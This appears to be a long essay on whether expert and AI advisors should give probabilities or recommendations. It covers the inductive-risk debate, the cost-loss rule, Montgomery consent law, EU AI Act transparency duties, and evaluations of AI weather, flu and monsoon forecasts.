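Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agrees that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, and infers that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. In his example, a batch of polio vaccine may contain live virus, and a physician wants to give it to a child and a vet to a pet monkey. The hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active virus" does not specify who will receive it, so nobody can work out how bad a mistake would be. The same evidence might justify injecting the monkey but not the child.

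Adopting the strictest user's standard does not help, because it is wrong for everyone less strict. Calling the well "unsafe" suits the family but costs the café an extra $120 and the farmer an extra $90. Jeffrey sees two alternatives. The scientist can give everyone the same probability, as with the "20%" in the table, and let them apply their own values, or can decide separately what to recommend to each user. Jeffrey's argument gives no reason to object to personal recommendations if the scientist knows what each user stands to lose.

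Rudner had anticipated the first answer. He says that announcing a probability of 20% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, so the scientist still has to make a value judgment, now about the probability. Jeffrey replies that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He admits that this is among the most serious difficulties for his view and that together the difficulties may be fatal to it. He also concedes that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a probability.

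People who think of a probability as someone's degree of belief have a better reply. On their view, the laboratory's 20% describes how confident the laboratory is, and it can be that confident without accepting any further hypothesis. Hatchwell has recently defended Jeffrey along related lines in *Individual values and inductive risk*, drawing on theories of rational belief.

Even if Rudner is right, the judgment that remains affects the users' decisions much less. None of the three users would act differently if the laboratory said 20% when 22% would have been more accurate, but all three would if it said "safe" instead of "unsafe".

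### Value judgments behind the number

The later debate is mostly about how the number comes to be 20%. The philosopher Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in 2000 with the example of research on whether dioxins cause cancer. Before scientists studying dioxins have any result to report, they must choose a level of statistical significance, decide how to read ambiguous data, and pick between a model that assumes some dose is harmless and one that doesn't. Each choice trades the risk of overestimating the danger, which could close useful businesses, against the risk of underestimating it, which could expose the public to a poison. Philosophers call the chance of such errors inductive risk. Douglas holds that scientists, like anyone else whose actions affect others, have a responsibility to consider the consequences of their errors.

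The laboratory might have the same problem. The 20% estimate could depend on a smudged culture plate. The chance of contamination is 35% if the technician counts the smudge as bacteria and 5% if not. A technician who is thinking of the baby may be inclined to count it.

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) separates two claims. The first is that scientists cannot avoid value judgments when the evidence doesn't settle a choice. Betz doubts this, because a scientist could roll a die, and it is hard to say which moral values that would express. The second is that scientists *should not* roll a die when the choice has serious consequences. He finds this argument conclusive, provided that scientists have to make the choice.

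Betz answers that they don't have to. The laboratory can report "between 5% and 35%, depending on how one reads the plate", and leave the smudge unresolved. If it doubts even that, it can weaken the claim further, for instance to "we cannot rule out contamination". Betz wants scientists to keep weakening a finding until it is as secure as facts policymakers already take for granted, such as that plutonium is toxic or that Africa is larger than Australia. His model is the guidance for Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) authors, which distinguishes six states of knowledge. In the best-understood state, authors can give a full probability distribution. As understanding decreases, they give a range, then an order of magnitude, then only the direction of change, and in the worst case they report that the matter is poorly understood. On Betz's reading, experts who cannot agree on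 a range should give only the order of magnitude.

Douglas had already replied to this kind of proposal, in a passage that Betz quotes, by arguing that a statement of uncertainty can itself be inaccurate and someone has to judge that it is accurate enough. Betz thinks the reply fails because a sufficiently weak statement leaves no doubt worth worrying about. He seems right that such statements exist. "The chance is between 0% and 100%" is beyond dispute, but it is no use to the family or the café. The laboratory has to stop weakening its claim somewhere between that and "20%", and the best place to stop depends on what the users need and how much an error would hurt them, so hedging reduces the advisor's value judgment but doesn't remove it. The standard of "beyond reasonable doubt" raises the same difficulty, since a doubt that a gardener can ignore may matter to the operator of a nuclear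 reactor.

Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, argues that advisors make value judgments when they report their beliefs. Experts may not choose what they privately believe, but a public statement is an action with consequences. Advisors often have to report on a scale that somebody else designed, and their beliefs may not fit it. The IPCC's scale, for example, uses "unlikely" for 0% to 33% and "about as likely as not" for 33% to 66%. The laboratory's range of 5% to 35% extends slightly above "unlikely". Choosing that word anyway might reassure people too much, while choosing "about as likely as not" would frighten them, and the evidence does not determine which mistake is worse.

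How much this matters depends on the scale. If the laboratory may report whole percentages, rounding will change almost nobody's decision. On the IPCC's verbal scale, even a precise 20% becomes "unlikely", as do 12% and 30%. The café should switch to other water at 30% but not at 20%, so the word doesn't help it choose.

The value judgments are harder to find in complex models. Parker, in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, examines the philosopher Eric Winsberg's argument that nobody can remove them from climate forecasts. Many scientists build a climate model over decades, he argues, and they give priority to whatever society cares about, such as surface temperature or drought. Those priorities affect the model's probabilities, and no single person can work out by how much. Parker objects that many of the choices had practical causes. A team may have added one process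 before another because it already had the code. She also points out that small changes to a model alter a precise probability but seldom move a finding from one broad category to another.

A language model's probabilities also depend on its developers' decisions about what to train it on and which mistakes to correct first. A user who reads "20%" can't trace the effect of those decisions. But the developers' priorities matter much less if testers find that the probabilities are calibrated for the user's kind of case.

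Suppose some value judgment is unavoidable. It still doesn't follow that the advisor should choose the threshold. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, imagines a perfectly rational scientist deciding whether to take a step, such as adopting a model or endorsing a claim, that may turn out to be right or wrong. The scientist should go ahead when the probability of being right exceeds

**t = (A − E) / [(A − E) + (R − M)]**

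where R is the value of going ahead and being right, E of going ahead and being wrong, M of holding back when going ahead would have been right, and A of holding back when it would have been wrong. For a warning that the well is contaminated, A = 0, E = −C, R = −C and M = −L, so the formula gives t = C/L, which is the cost-loss rule again. The formula itself does not specify whose losses to enter. Dressel shows that the ideal scientist *could* count only gains and losses to science, and so is not forced to consult moral values. He argues that in some cases the scientist nevertheless should.

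The opposing argument appeals to the user's autonomy. Dressel reconstructs it as an objection to advice that removes an option the user might have wanted, without the user's consent, because of the advisor's own values. The laboratory's verdict of "unsafe" meets all three conditions, but it would not if the farmer had asked the laboratory to apply an agreed threshold.

The same objection applies on a larger scale to public advice. *The Myth of Objective Scientists*, in Issues in Science and Technology, criticises Douglas for inviting politicised advice. In her hypothetical case of air pollution, the remedy is cheap, so policymakers would probably adopt it on weak evidence whatever the scientists did. In hard cases, the remedy is expensive and creates winners and losers, and scientists are unlikely to agree on whose losses matter more.

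Two obvious remedies are to use values the public would endorse and to disclose the values used. *On elephants and octopuses* argues that neither is satisfactory, because experts may not know which values they have used. Some are built into standard methods that nobody chose with those values in mind. This is a good objection to relying on disclosure alone, but a weaker one to publishing a probability and its track record, which users can check without knowing anyone's values.

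### When the advisor is unsure of the 20%

The laboratory could report its 20% alone, or add that the figure might be anywhere from 5% to 35%. Suppose the two readings of the smudged plate, which give 5% and 35%, are equally plausible. Their average is 20%, and only that average matters to someone who must act now and wants the lowest average cost. The café's expected loss from using the well is half of $120 plus half of $840, which is the same $480 as before.

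The range becomes useful if the café can wait. A second test that showed which reading was right would let the café use the well at 5% and bring in water at 35%, for an average cost of $360, so the test is worth up to $120 to the café. The test is worth nothing to the family, which should avoid the well on either reading, or to the farmer, who should use the well on either. If the 20% came instead from long experience with similar wells, there would be no smudge to resolve and re-examining the plate would waste everyone's money. When further testing is possible, the best action can therefore depend on where a probability came from as well as on its size.

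Uncertainty about a probability also matters to anyone responsible for many cases. Suppose the technician has to interpret the same kind of smudge for 1,000 wells. If each well independently had a 20% chance of contamination, a health authority could expect close to 200 bad wells, and almost never more than 240. But if the same interpretation is right for every well, the number will be near 50 or near 350. An authority with tankers for 250 wells would be well prepared in the first situation but might be overwhelmed in the second. The overseer of an AI system that makes thousands of similar decisions faces the same problem, because a mistaken assumption in the monitor would affect all of its probabilities together.

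Finally, some people prefer to plan for the worst plausible figure. A café owner who plans for 35% will bring in other water, while one who averages the plausible figures will not. If the laboratory reported only 35% to be on the safe side, it would be making that choice for the owner and again setting the threshold, though less visibly.

Leaving the range out can mislead people about how much the advisor knows. Parker points out that an expert needs a great deal of knowledge to justify saying 0.38 instead of 0.37 or 0.39, and that climate scientists do not have it. In its 2007 report, the IPCC judged it "likely" (a probability of at least 66%) that warming would fall between 40% below and 60% above the average of the leading models' projections. Several individual studies had given narrower ranges a probability of 90%, so the panel's experts were less confident than those figures would suggest.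 Another prominent study advised users to rely on its probabilities between the 10% and 90% levels but not beyond, even though it acknowledged omitting some significant sources of uncertainty. Parker describes the underlying problem as experts publishing estimates that they would not fully endorse.

A reasonable minimum, then, is that an AI advisor should not state "20%" if its evidence supports only "somewhere from 5% to 35%". But the café can't tell from that range alone whether to act, because its ratio of 0.25 lies inside it, and users may not know whether the middle of the range is more likely than the ends. The advisor can help by giving both the estimate and the range, as in "about 20%, but a second test could move it to 5% or 35%".

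Verbal levels of confidence are harder to use. The IPCC sometimes attaches one to a probability, as when it reported with "medium confidence" that 1983–2012 was "likely" (a 66–100% probability) the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere. A reader can't tell whether to lower that probability, widen its range, or leave it alone, and the panel's author teams have combined the two scales in different ways. The probability words are also hard to interpret on their own. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* describes an experiment in which people read sentences from the 2007 report and put numbers on the terms. Their numbers differed significantly from the official meanings, even when they had those meanings in front of them.

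### What the law asks for

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered how much a doctor must tell a patient. Nadine Montgomery was small and had diabetes. About 9% to 10% of diabetic mothers who give birth vaginally face shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders become stuck. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk, because the chance of grave injury to the baby was very small and because, she said, women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did become stuck, and the baby was left with severe disabilities.

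The court held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives to the treatment. A risk is material if "a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance" to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. Under earlier law, this duty had depended largely on what a responsible body of doctors would disclose. The new test let the patient, rather than the profession, decide which risks matter. The obstetrician had not disclosed the risk because many women would choose differently if they knew about it, but under the new test that was a reason to tell them.

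The judgment doesn't require doctors to give a probability. The court refused to reduce materiality to percentages, since it also depends on the nature of the risk and on what the patient hopes to gain. It added that bombarding a patient with technical information does not fulfil the duty. A doctor who knew of a 20% chance of serious injury and said only "it's safe" would almost certainly fail the test, but one who explained in plain words that the injury was a real possibility, what it would mean and how to avoid it could pass. Doctors may withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the same court held that the doctor's professional judgment also determines which alternative treatments are reasonable enough to discuss.

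The European Union's AI Act imposes duties that apply more directly to AI advisors, but only to those it classifies as high-risk, such as systems that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 13 requires these systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank. The provider must supply instructions that include the system's expected accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people.

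Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, especially when the system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions.

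Neither article requires a probability for each case. A bank's system could apparently comply by answering "decline", with a manual that gives its overall accuracy. But overall accuracy is little help in judging a particular applicant. The system might answer "decline" for both a 20% and a 90% chance of default, and an overseer who sees only that word has the power to override it but little idea of when to do so. One could argue that correct interpretation sometimes requires the probability, but the text leaves that to the provider's design and to later standards and court decisions. The duties are also owed mainly to the deployer, and Article 13 does not entitle the loan applicant to the bank's estimate of default risk.

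The Act entered into force in August 2024. Under the Act as adopted, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026 in areas such as recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, so the final dates depend on the outcome.

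### The case for recommendations

Both laws leave room for an advisor that names an action, and there are good reasons to want one, the simplest being that it saves time. An overseer who spends 20 seconds on each of 600 commands from an AI agent needs more than three hours. If the overseer's company has set a threshold in advance by weighing the downside of a pause against what it could prevent, the monitor can apply that threshold and show only the commands that exceed it. Dressel's objection about consent does not apply in this case, because the company set the threshold.

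Some people also find probabilities hard to use. A parent who hears "20%" may think "probably fine" and give the baby the water, at an expected cost of $1,000. Following the recommendation "Don't give this to the baby" would have cost $50. By Blackwell's theorem, an ideal user never does worse with the probability than with the recommendation, but real people may. How often they do is an empirical question, and several experiments have compared the two directly.

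When the advisor knows how bad each outcome would be for the user, a recommendation can serve the user as well as a probability. The laboratory could tell the family to avoid the well, and the café and the farmer to use it, and all three would do exactly as well as they do after "20%" in the table. This is Jeffrey's second way out, which was impractical for a scientist with thousands of readers, but an AI assistant can ask each user a few questions. However, users often don't know how bad each outcome would be for them, and their situation can change after they answer. A recommendation also gives them no probability to adjust using their own information, such as the news that two neighbours have fallen ill.

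An advisor's errors may also cost the advisor money. Suppose the laboratory would pay $10,000 in damages for a wrong "safe" but lose only $50 in complaints over a wrong "unsafe". Its threshold for saying "unsafe" would then be 50/10,050, or about 0.5%, which is stricter than even the family's. With that threshold, the farmer would haul water nearly every week to protect the laboratory from lawsuits. An AI developer who fears one notorious failure more than a thousand needless warnings has the same incentive. Users can't detect this from a recommendation alone, but they could if the probability were available on request.

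The laboratory can also include its threshold in the advice. Betz counts statements that an action is advisable given certain values as legitimate hedged findings. For the well, the laboratory could say, "Use other water unless that would cost you more than a fifth of what contamination would." The family, the café and the farmer would each reach the right decision. This sentence contains the same information as "20%", and someone who has never worked with probabilities can follow it by comparing two amounts of money.

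## Records of real forecasting systems

Weather services keep their old forecasts, so a researcher can replay a past year, apply a user's costs to each day's forecast, and add up what that user would have paid. These replays are easy to run, and researchers have run many of them. But they can't show how people use the forecasts they receive. To learn that, researchers have to send people forecasts and track what happens next.

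### Value curves for AI weather models

In December 2024, Google DeepMind published GenCast, an AI model that forecasts the world's weather up to 15 days ahead. *GenCast predicts weather and the risks of extreme conditions* (Price and Willson, 2024) reports that GenCast beat ENS, the European weather centre's physics-based system, on 97.2% of 1,320 measures of accuracy. Both systems produce an ensemble, a set of about 50 forecasts, each describing one way the weather could develop.

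Developers trained most earlier AI weather models to give a single forecast that minimised squared error, so the forecast was close to the mean of the possible outcomes. Averaging possible storms blurs them and makes the winds too weak. For example, if a storm will pass either north or south of a port, bringing a 20 m/s wind from the west in one case and from the east in the other, the two winds average to zero although a gale is certain. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) found this bias toward weak winds in GraphCast, DeepMind's earlier single-forecast model, but very little of it in their own model, GenCast. GenCast starts each of its 50 forecasts from different random noise, so every one is a sharp, plausible state of the atmosphere. A harbour master can count the forecasts that show a gale, and if ten do, the estimated probability of a gale is 20%.

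Price and colleagues trained GenCast on weather from 1979 to 2018 and tested it on 2019. They measured its relative economic value in forecasting heat that a place would see about once in seven years. For a city where staging relief supplies costs a twentieth of the harm it prevents, GenCast's value one day ahead was 1.9 times that of ENS. For tropical cyclones and a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, GenCast's value was 11% higher than that of ENS one day ahead, 38% higher at three days and 106% higher at five. These are ratios between two values, so a gain of 106% could mean a rise from about 0.1 to 0.2 or from about 0.4 to 0.8, with very different savings.

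An ensemble of 50 forecasts is also coarse for users with such low ratios. The smallest probability it can show above zero is 2%, so a user with a ratio of 0.01 has to act whenever even one forecast contains a cyclone. If the true chance is 1% and the 50 forecasts are independent draws, the ensemble will show a probability of zero about 60% of the time. People whose protection is very cheap therefore have the most to gain from larger ensembles.

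Google has replaced GenCast twice. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes the first replacement, now called WeatherNext 2. It combines four separately trained networks and produces a forecast eight times faster than GenCast. In retrospective forecasts of 2023, its value curves matched GenCast's for extreme heat and were higher for extreme wind. Its curves for cyclone tracks were higher at almost every ratio at which either model was useful, especially at low ratios and several days ahead. Google announced the current model in September 2026, in *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model*. According to the abstract of *WeatherNext 3*, the model uses the latest satellite data, can start a new forecast every hour, and predicts surface weather on a finer grid.

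The advantage of ensembles over single forecasts, which Richardson measured in 2001–02, persists in AI systems. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares the two for forecasts made one day ahead. For unusually warm weather, the single forecast had value only for cost-loss ratios between 0.06 and 0.56, and the ensemble for ratios between 0.01 and 0.71. For unusually cold weather, the single forecast's range was 0.05 to 0.71 and the ensemble's was 0.01 to 0.89. The raisin driers and nearly all the orchards in Richardson's short list of real ratios are at 0.05 or below, where the single forecast is of little or no use.

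The people in these replays are ideal users who know their ratio, read 20% as 20%, and act whenever the probability is high enough, however many false alarms they have just had. Some also benefit from hindsight. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which describes a model of extreme rain over the next six hours, tries every possible threshold for each user and reports the best result, a practice that Laugesen and colleagues criticised. A value curve is good evidence that one forecast contains more usable information than another, but as an estimate of money saved, it is closer to an upper limit.

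### Two similar models on three tasks

A value curve covers one limit at a time, but a forecasting centre usually wants one overall score. For ensembles, this is usually the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier score over every possible limit. It gives errors about whether the temperature will fall below 17°C the same weight as errors about whether it will fall below −2°C, even though a fruit grower cares only about −2°C.

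Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective*, simulated users who chose the action with the lowest expected cost in three tasks. The simulations used 50-member ensembles for 2021 from ENS and from ArchesWeatherGen, an AI model, with forecasts up to 15 days ahead.

In the frost task, a crop dies at or below some temperature and is safe three degrees above it, with damage falling steadily in between. A missed frost costs up to 10c and needless protection up to 10(1 − c), where c is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers varied. If D is the expected share of the crop that would die without protection, protecting is cheaper when

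10c × D > 10(1 − c) × (1 − D), or **D > 1 − c**.

This is the cost-loss rule with a ratio of 1 − c, except that damage can now be partial. For a crop that dies at −2°C, with c = 0.7, D is 0.35 if 10 of the 50 forecasts are at −2°C or colder, 15 are at −0.5°C, where half the crop dies, and 25 are above 1°C. The expected cost is 1.95 with protection and 2.45 without it, so the grower should protect the crop.

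The heat task has the same structure, with protection for vulnerable people instead of crops. In the wind task, the operator of an offshore wind farm promises to deliver between 10% and 100% of capacity, in steps of 10%, or shuts the turbines off for a small fixed cost. A larger promise earns more, but the operator must buy expensive power to cover any shortfall.

| Task | Standard scores | Results of the decisions |
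|---|---|---|
| Frost | Similar, with the AI model slightly worse at 7 and 10 days | AI model better for crops that survive to low temperatures; its lead shrinks or reverses for tender crops |
| Heat | Similar | AI model often better when the harmful temperature is high, and better around the Mediterranean than in central Europe |
| Wind power | AI model slightly worse one day ahead | Small differences, but the AI model's users paid slightly less one day ahead |

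The wind result matters most for forecasts one day ahead, because operators sell most of their power on the day-ahead market. At that horizon, an operator who chose a model by its CRPS would have picked the slightly more expensive one.

Raeth and Ludwig's main measure is the cost gap, the difference between the cost a user expected and the cost that followed. They calculate it for each forecast before averaging, so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. Calculated this way, the measure can reward overconfidence. Suppose the true chance of a killing frost is 20% each night, and a missed frost and needless protection each cost 5. The grower rightly leaves the crop unprotected. With a forecast of 20%, the grower expects a cost of 1, which is wrong by 1 on four nights out of five and by 4 on the fifth, for an average gap of 1.6. A forecast of 0% would lead to the same action and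 the same bills, but its average gap would be only 1.0. This could favor the AI model, whose temperature ensembles were the more overconfident of the two.

Users' actual costs are more reliable evidence. They showed a similar pattern for frost and a weaker one for heat, so the changes in ranking are probably real but smaller than the cost gaps suggest. For wind power, the models sometimes ranked in opposite orders on the two measures.

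Raeth and Ludwig also invented their tasks, because they looked for weather decisions already written as cost functions and found none. They used one year of data on a coarse grid and checked each model against a different reconstruction of the weather. Their study is better at showing that a general score can mislead a particular user than at showing which model a fruit grower should choose.

### Too many warnings or too few

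Models with similar overall accuracy can make different kinds of mistakes. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) examines forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The European centre's high-resolution physics model, HRES, missed the fewest records of all three kinds, but it predicted heat records about one and a half times as often as they occurred. Three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, all predicted records too rarely. In a score that counts both false alarms and misses, false alarms made up between 65% and 86% of the physics model's error, while misses generally dominated the AI models' error. Another common score is calculated only from occasions when an extreme happened, so it leaves out most of the physics model's error and ranks the models differently.

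Which mistakes are worse depends on the user. As an illustration, imagine 1,000 days of which 100 are damaging. A sensitive model warns before 80 of them and gives 120 false alarms. A more reluctant one warns before 60 and gives 30 false alarms. With expenses in units of the loss L and a cost-loss ratio of a, the bills are:

- sensitive model: 200a + 20
- reluctant model: 90a + 40

They are equal when a is 0.18. Users with cheaper protection should follow the sensitive model, and the rest should follow the reluctant one.

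In the World Bank working paper *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes* (2026), Olivetti, Messori and colleagues found that in some southern European cities, HRES was the better choice where protection was cheap relative to the possible loss, while AIFS, the European centre's AI model, was better where protection was more expensive. They compared the two models using five-day forecasts of temperature and wind from March 2024 to March 2025, as documented in *Reproducibility package for Assessing The Real-World Economic Value Of Weather Forecasts* (2026).

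The working paper also drops the assumption that each day's loss is separate. *From Forecast Skill to Forecast Value* (2026), a conference abstract by the same team, describes one penalty for losses that grow when a forecaster misses several events in a row and another for the trust that users lose after repeated false alarms. These penalties often changed which model was worth more. In the invented example, if misses tend to come in runs and this raises the average loss from a miss by half, the bills become 200a + 30 and 90a + 60. The dividing line moves from 0.18 to 0.27, and every user whose ratio is between those values should switch to the sensitive model. A penalty for lost trust would move the line the other way. The sizes of both penalties are assumptions, as they were in Roulston and Smith's model of villagers who stop listening.

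A city with a calibrated probability could instead set its own threshold, and lower it when a second miss would be especially harmful.

### One severe flu season in seven

The cost-loss method has recently spread to epidemics. In *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation*, Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues (January 2026) applied it to FluSight, a competition in which research groups send the US Centers for Disease Control weekly probability forecasts of influenza. They consider a hypothetical health agency that must decide in autumn whether to prepare for a severe season, for instance by buying more vaccine and advertising it. A season counts as severe if influenza-like illness accounts for more than 6.6% of outpatient visits at its peak. Their value score is the same as relative economic value, and it compares each model with the historical frequency of severe seasons,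 32% in the study.

The table gives each model's value averaged over ratios from 0.05 to 0.95, next to its standing in FluSight's own evaluation, which used a version of the logarithmic score.

| Model | Average value | Standing on the log score |
|---|---|---|
| CU-BMA | 0.47 | Second worst |
| ReichLab-KDE (past seasons only) | 0.06 | Worst |
| Delphi-Density1 | −0.10 | Close to the best |
| Delphi-Density2 | −0.10 | Best |
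| LANL-DBM | −0.18 | Close to the best |
| ReichLab-KCDE | −0.24 | Close to the best |
| CU-EAKFC-SIRS | −2.60 | In between |

The two models with the highest average value did worst on the log score, while the other five ranked in much the same order on both. Gerlee and colleagues see no clear relationship between the two rankings, and partly explain this with a calculation. If one forecaster overestimates a bell-shaped quantity and another underestimates it by the same amount, their expected log scores are equal. But if the first therefore recommends preparing and the second recommends against it, the agency's expected costs differ by C − pL, where p is the true probability. When C is less than pL, the forecaster who overestimates saves the agency money.

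The data are too limited to show which model an agency should use. Only seven seasons had usable forecasts, and only the winter of 2017–18 was severe. CU-BMA's forecast probability of a severe season was 54.5% for that winter, 38.5% for one mild season, and less than 10% for the other five. An agency with a ratio of 0.5 would have prepared only for the severe season, and the forecasts would have had a perfect value of 1. If the probability for that season had been 45% instead, the same agency would never have prepared, and the value would have been 0.

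The large negative numbers also come from that season. At a ratio of 0.05, an agency that relied on the historical 32% would have prepared every year, at a total cost of 0.35, where 1 is the loss from one severe season. An agency that used the model and never prepared as a result would have borne the full loss of 1. Perfect foresight would have cost 0.05, so the model's value at that ratio is (0.35 − 1)/(0.35 − 0.05), or about −2.2. One miss can therefore outweigh good results across most of the other ratios. The log scores also covered a wider set of seasonal predictions, so some of the disagreement may come from comparing different forecasts.

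A model's measured value also depends on the baseline. Severe seasons made up 14% of this short record, well below the 32% that the baseline assumes. At a cost-loss ratio of 0.2, the baseline agency prepares every year, which costs as much as 1.4 losses, while never preparing would have cost 1. CU-BMA's value is 0.83 against the baseline and 0.75 against never preparing. The difference is small here, but a model that only just beat the baseline might have done worse than never preparing.

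### From hurricane models to public forecasts

Most people in a hurricane's path receive model predictions through official forecasters. AFP reported in November 2026, in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, that the US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools. That model extends WeatherNext 2, and Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that it gives up to an extra day of warning. Forecasters weigh the model's predictions against physics-based and statistical guidance and write one official track.

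The center has long used its past errors to show the uncertainty in that track. To make its forecast cone, it draws a circle around each forecast position, large enough to have contained the storm's center in two-thirds of recent cases, and joins the circles. To calculate wind-speed probabilities, it generates about a thousand variations on the official forecast, with errors like those of recent years, and counts how many bring damaging winds to each place.

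The cone is a prediction set for the storm's centre. It does not show how likely the winds are to reach any particular house, and people outside it can still be in danger, partly because storms are wide and partly because about a third of centres fall outside the circle. If a nursing home should evacuate at a 5% chance of hurricane-force winds, its manager needs the wind-speed probability, an exceedance probability for a named place.

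Reports based on past errors also lag when forecasts improve. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, wrote in September 2026 in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that DeepMind's model had predicted tracks up to 30% more accurately than the official forecasts at five days so far that season. If official errors shrank by 30% and followed a bell curve in each direction, a circle sized for the old errors would contain the centre almost 90% of the time instead of 67%. The cone would be too wide for its stated 67% until the error record reflected the improvement. An ensemble avoids this lag because its spread comes from forecasts of the current storm, but somebody has to check that the spread is calibrated.

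Smaller track errors should lead to better evacuation decisions, but the track record itself contains no information about who left and who stayed.

### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent weekly forecasts of the monsoon's local arrival to 38 million farmers in 13 states. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) designed the system that produced the forecasts around decision theory, and describe it in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*.

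Farmers who sow after the first rain can lose the crop if a dry spell follows. The designers therefore defined onset as the start of a five-day wet spell that brings at least a typical amount of rain for the place and is not followed by a ten-day dry spell within the next 30 days. They counted only dates after the monsoon had reached Kerala, in the far south, because farmers in focus groups did not consider April and May rain to be monsoon rain.

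They sent probabilities because they could not know what each farmer should do. A farmer with irrigation, drought-tolerant seed or a family wage from outside farming can risk sowing early. A 30% chance of a false start may be acceptable to that farmer but too dangerous for a neighbour who lives from the crop alone. The message "onset is not expected in the next two weeks" would apply the same probability threshold to both. The paper's Proposition 1 uses Blackwell's theorem to show that, if the probabilities are calibrated, no farmer does worse on average with them than with a yes/no message made from them. Since the theorem assumes that farmers understand the numbers, the team used focus groups to help choose the wording.

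Proposition 2 says that farmers who take a forecast at face value are certain not to lose from it, on average, only if it is calibrated and already includes what they knew. Before the monsoon, every farmer knows at least whether the rains have started. In one area of central India, 9% of onsets in the historical record fell in the week after 26 June. But if the fields are still dry on 26 June, all earlier dates are ruled out, and the chance of onset in that week rises to about 42%. The paper's two figures imply that the earlier dates account for about 79% of onsets, and 9% is about 42% of the remaining 21%.

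A farmer who should hire labour when the chance of onset is above 25% would hire based on a dry field and the date, but would wait if they believed an official forecast of 9%. A forecast can therefore summarise past years accurately and still leave its readers worse off.

The designers turned this calculation into a statistical model of "evolving expectations" and used it as their baseline. It is harder to beat than the usual baseline, a fixed calendar. Almost any forecast looks good against a fixed calendar in a late year. Before calibration, Google's NeuralGCM, one of the AI models they considered, was overconfident and did worse than the new baseline. Even after calibration, it did worse on some measures at longer range. The team concluded that AI forecasts alone were not fit to send out more than a week ahead.

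They instead sent forecasts from a blended model. For each of the next four weeks, the model takes the evolving-expectations probability and the heaviest five-day and lightest ten-day rainfall predicted by NeuralGCM and by AIFS. A logistic regression converts these inputs into five probabilities, one for onset in each of the four weeks and one for onset later. The regression includes products of the inputs, so the weight on a predicted wet spell can depend on the time of year. This helps because identifying onset requires knowing about dry spells a month after the first rain, which is further ahead than the AI models can usefully predict. The blend gives a predicted wet spell less weight when false starts are common for the date and more when true onset is likely.

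Fitting the regression to past outcomes also calibrates the probabilities. The regression can rely mostly on the AI models for forecasts one week ahead and mostly on the calendar for forecasts four weeks ahead, which a fixed average of the models cannot do. But it needs 144 weights, because each of the four outcomes uses nine terms for each of four weeks. Daily forecasts over the same period would need about 7,000, which is one reason the messages gave weeks rather than days.

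The team tested the blend by leaving out each year from 2000 to 2024 in turn and predicting it from the others. The table shows the improvement over the fixed calendar for forecasts up to four weeks ahead. The ranked probability score is related to the Brier score and gives partial credit for predicting onset in a neighbouring week.

| Period | Brier score | Ranked probability score | Area under the ROC curve |
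|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2024 | 5–10% better | 20–25% better | 3–5 points higher |
| 2025, as sent | About 20% better | About 20% better | About 20 points higher |

In 2000–2024, the Brier score one week ahead was about 15% better than the stricter baseline's, and some advantage remained at four weeks. In a separate test on 1965–1978, the advantage lasted three weeks.

The blend's 2025 figures look better than usual mainly because the calendar was so inaccurate that year. The blend itself was about as accurate as in a typical year. The monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, then stopped advancing on 29 May for more than two weeks. The blend predicted this pause, and the team archived the forecasts publicly as they were produced, so nobody could adjust them afterwards. But the results cover only one season and at most 28 grid cells, each about 200 kilometres across. In seven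 cells, onset came before any forecast went out, and in five others one forecast went out one to three days too late. The scores exclude these late forecasts, although farmers received them.

### Why one harvest cannot show whether the forecasts helped

Aitken and colleagues prove in Proposition 3 that a one-season randomised trial comparing the harvests of farmers who did and did not receive forecasts cannot in general measure the forecasts' average benefit, however many farmers take part.

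Neighbouring farmers share the same weather, so a trial needs more seasons and regions, not just more farmers, to estimate a forecast's average value. For example, suppose a forecast gives an 80% chance of a false start, waiting to sow costs $10 a field, and sowing into a false start loses $50. Farmers who wait because of the forecast gain $30 on average, since 80% of $50 is $40, less the $10. But in any one season the trial will measure a gain of $40 if the false start happens or a loss of $10 if it doesn't. Adding a million farmers would make either figure more precise without bringing it closer to $30.

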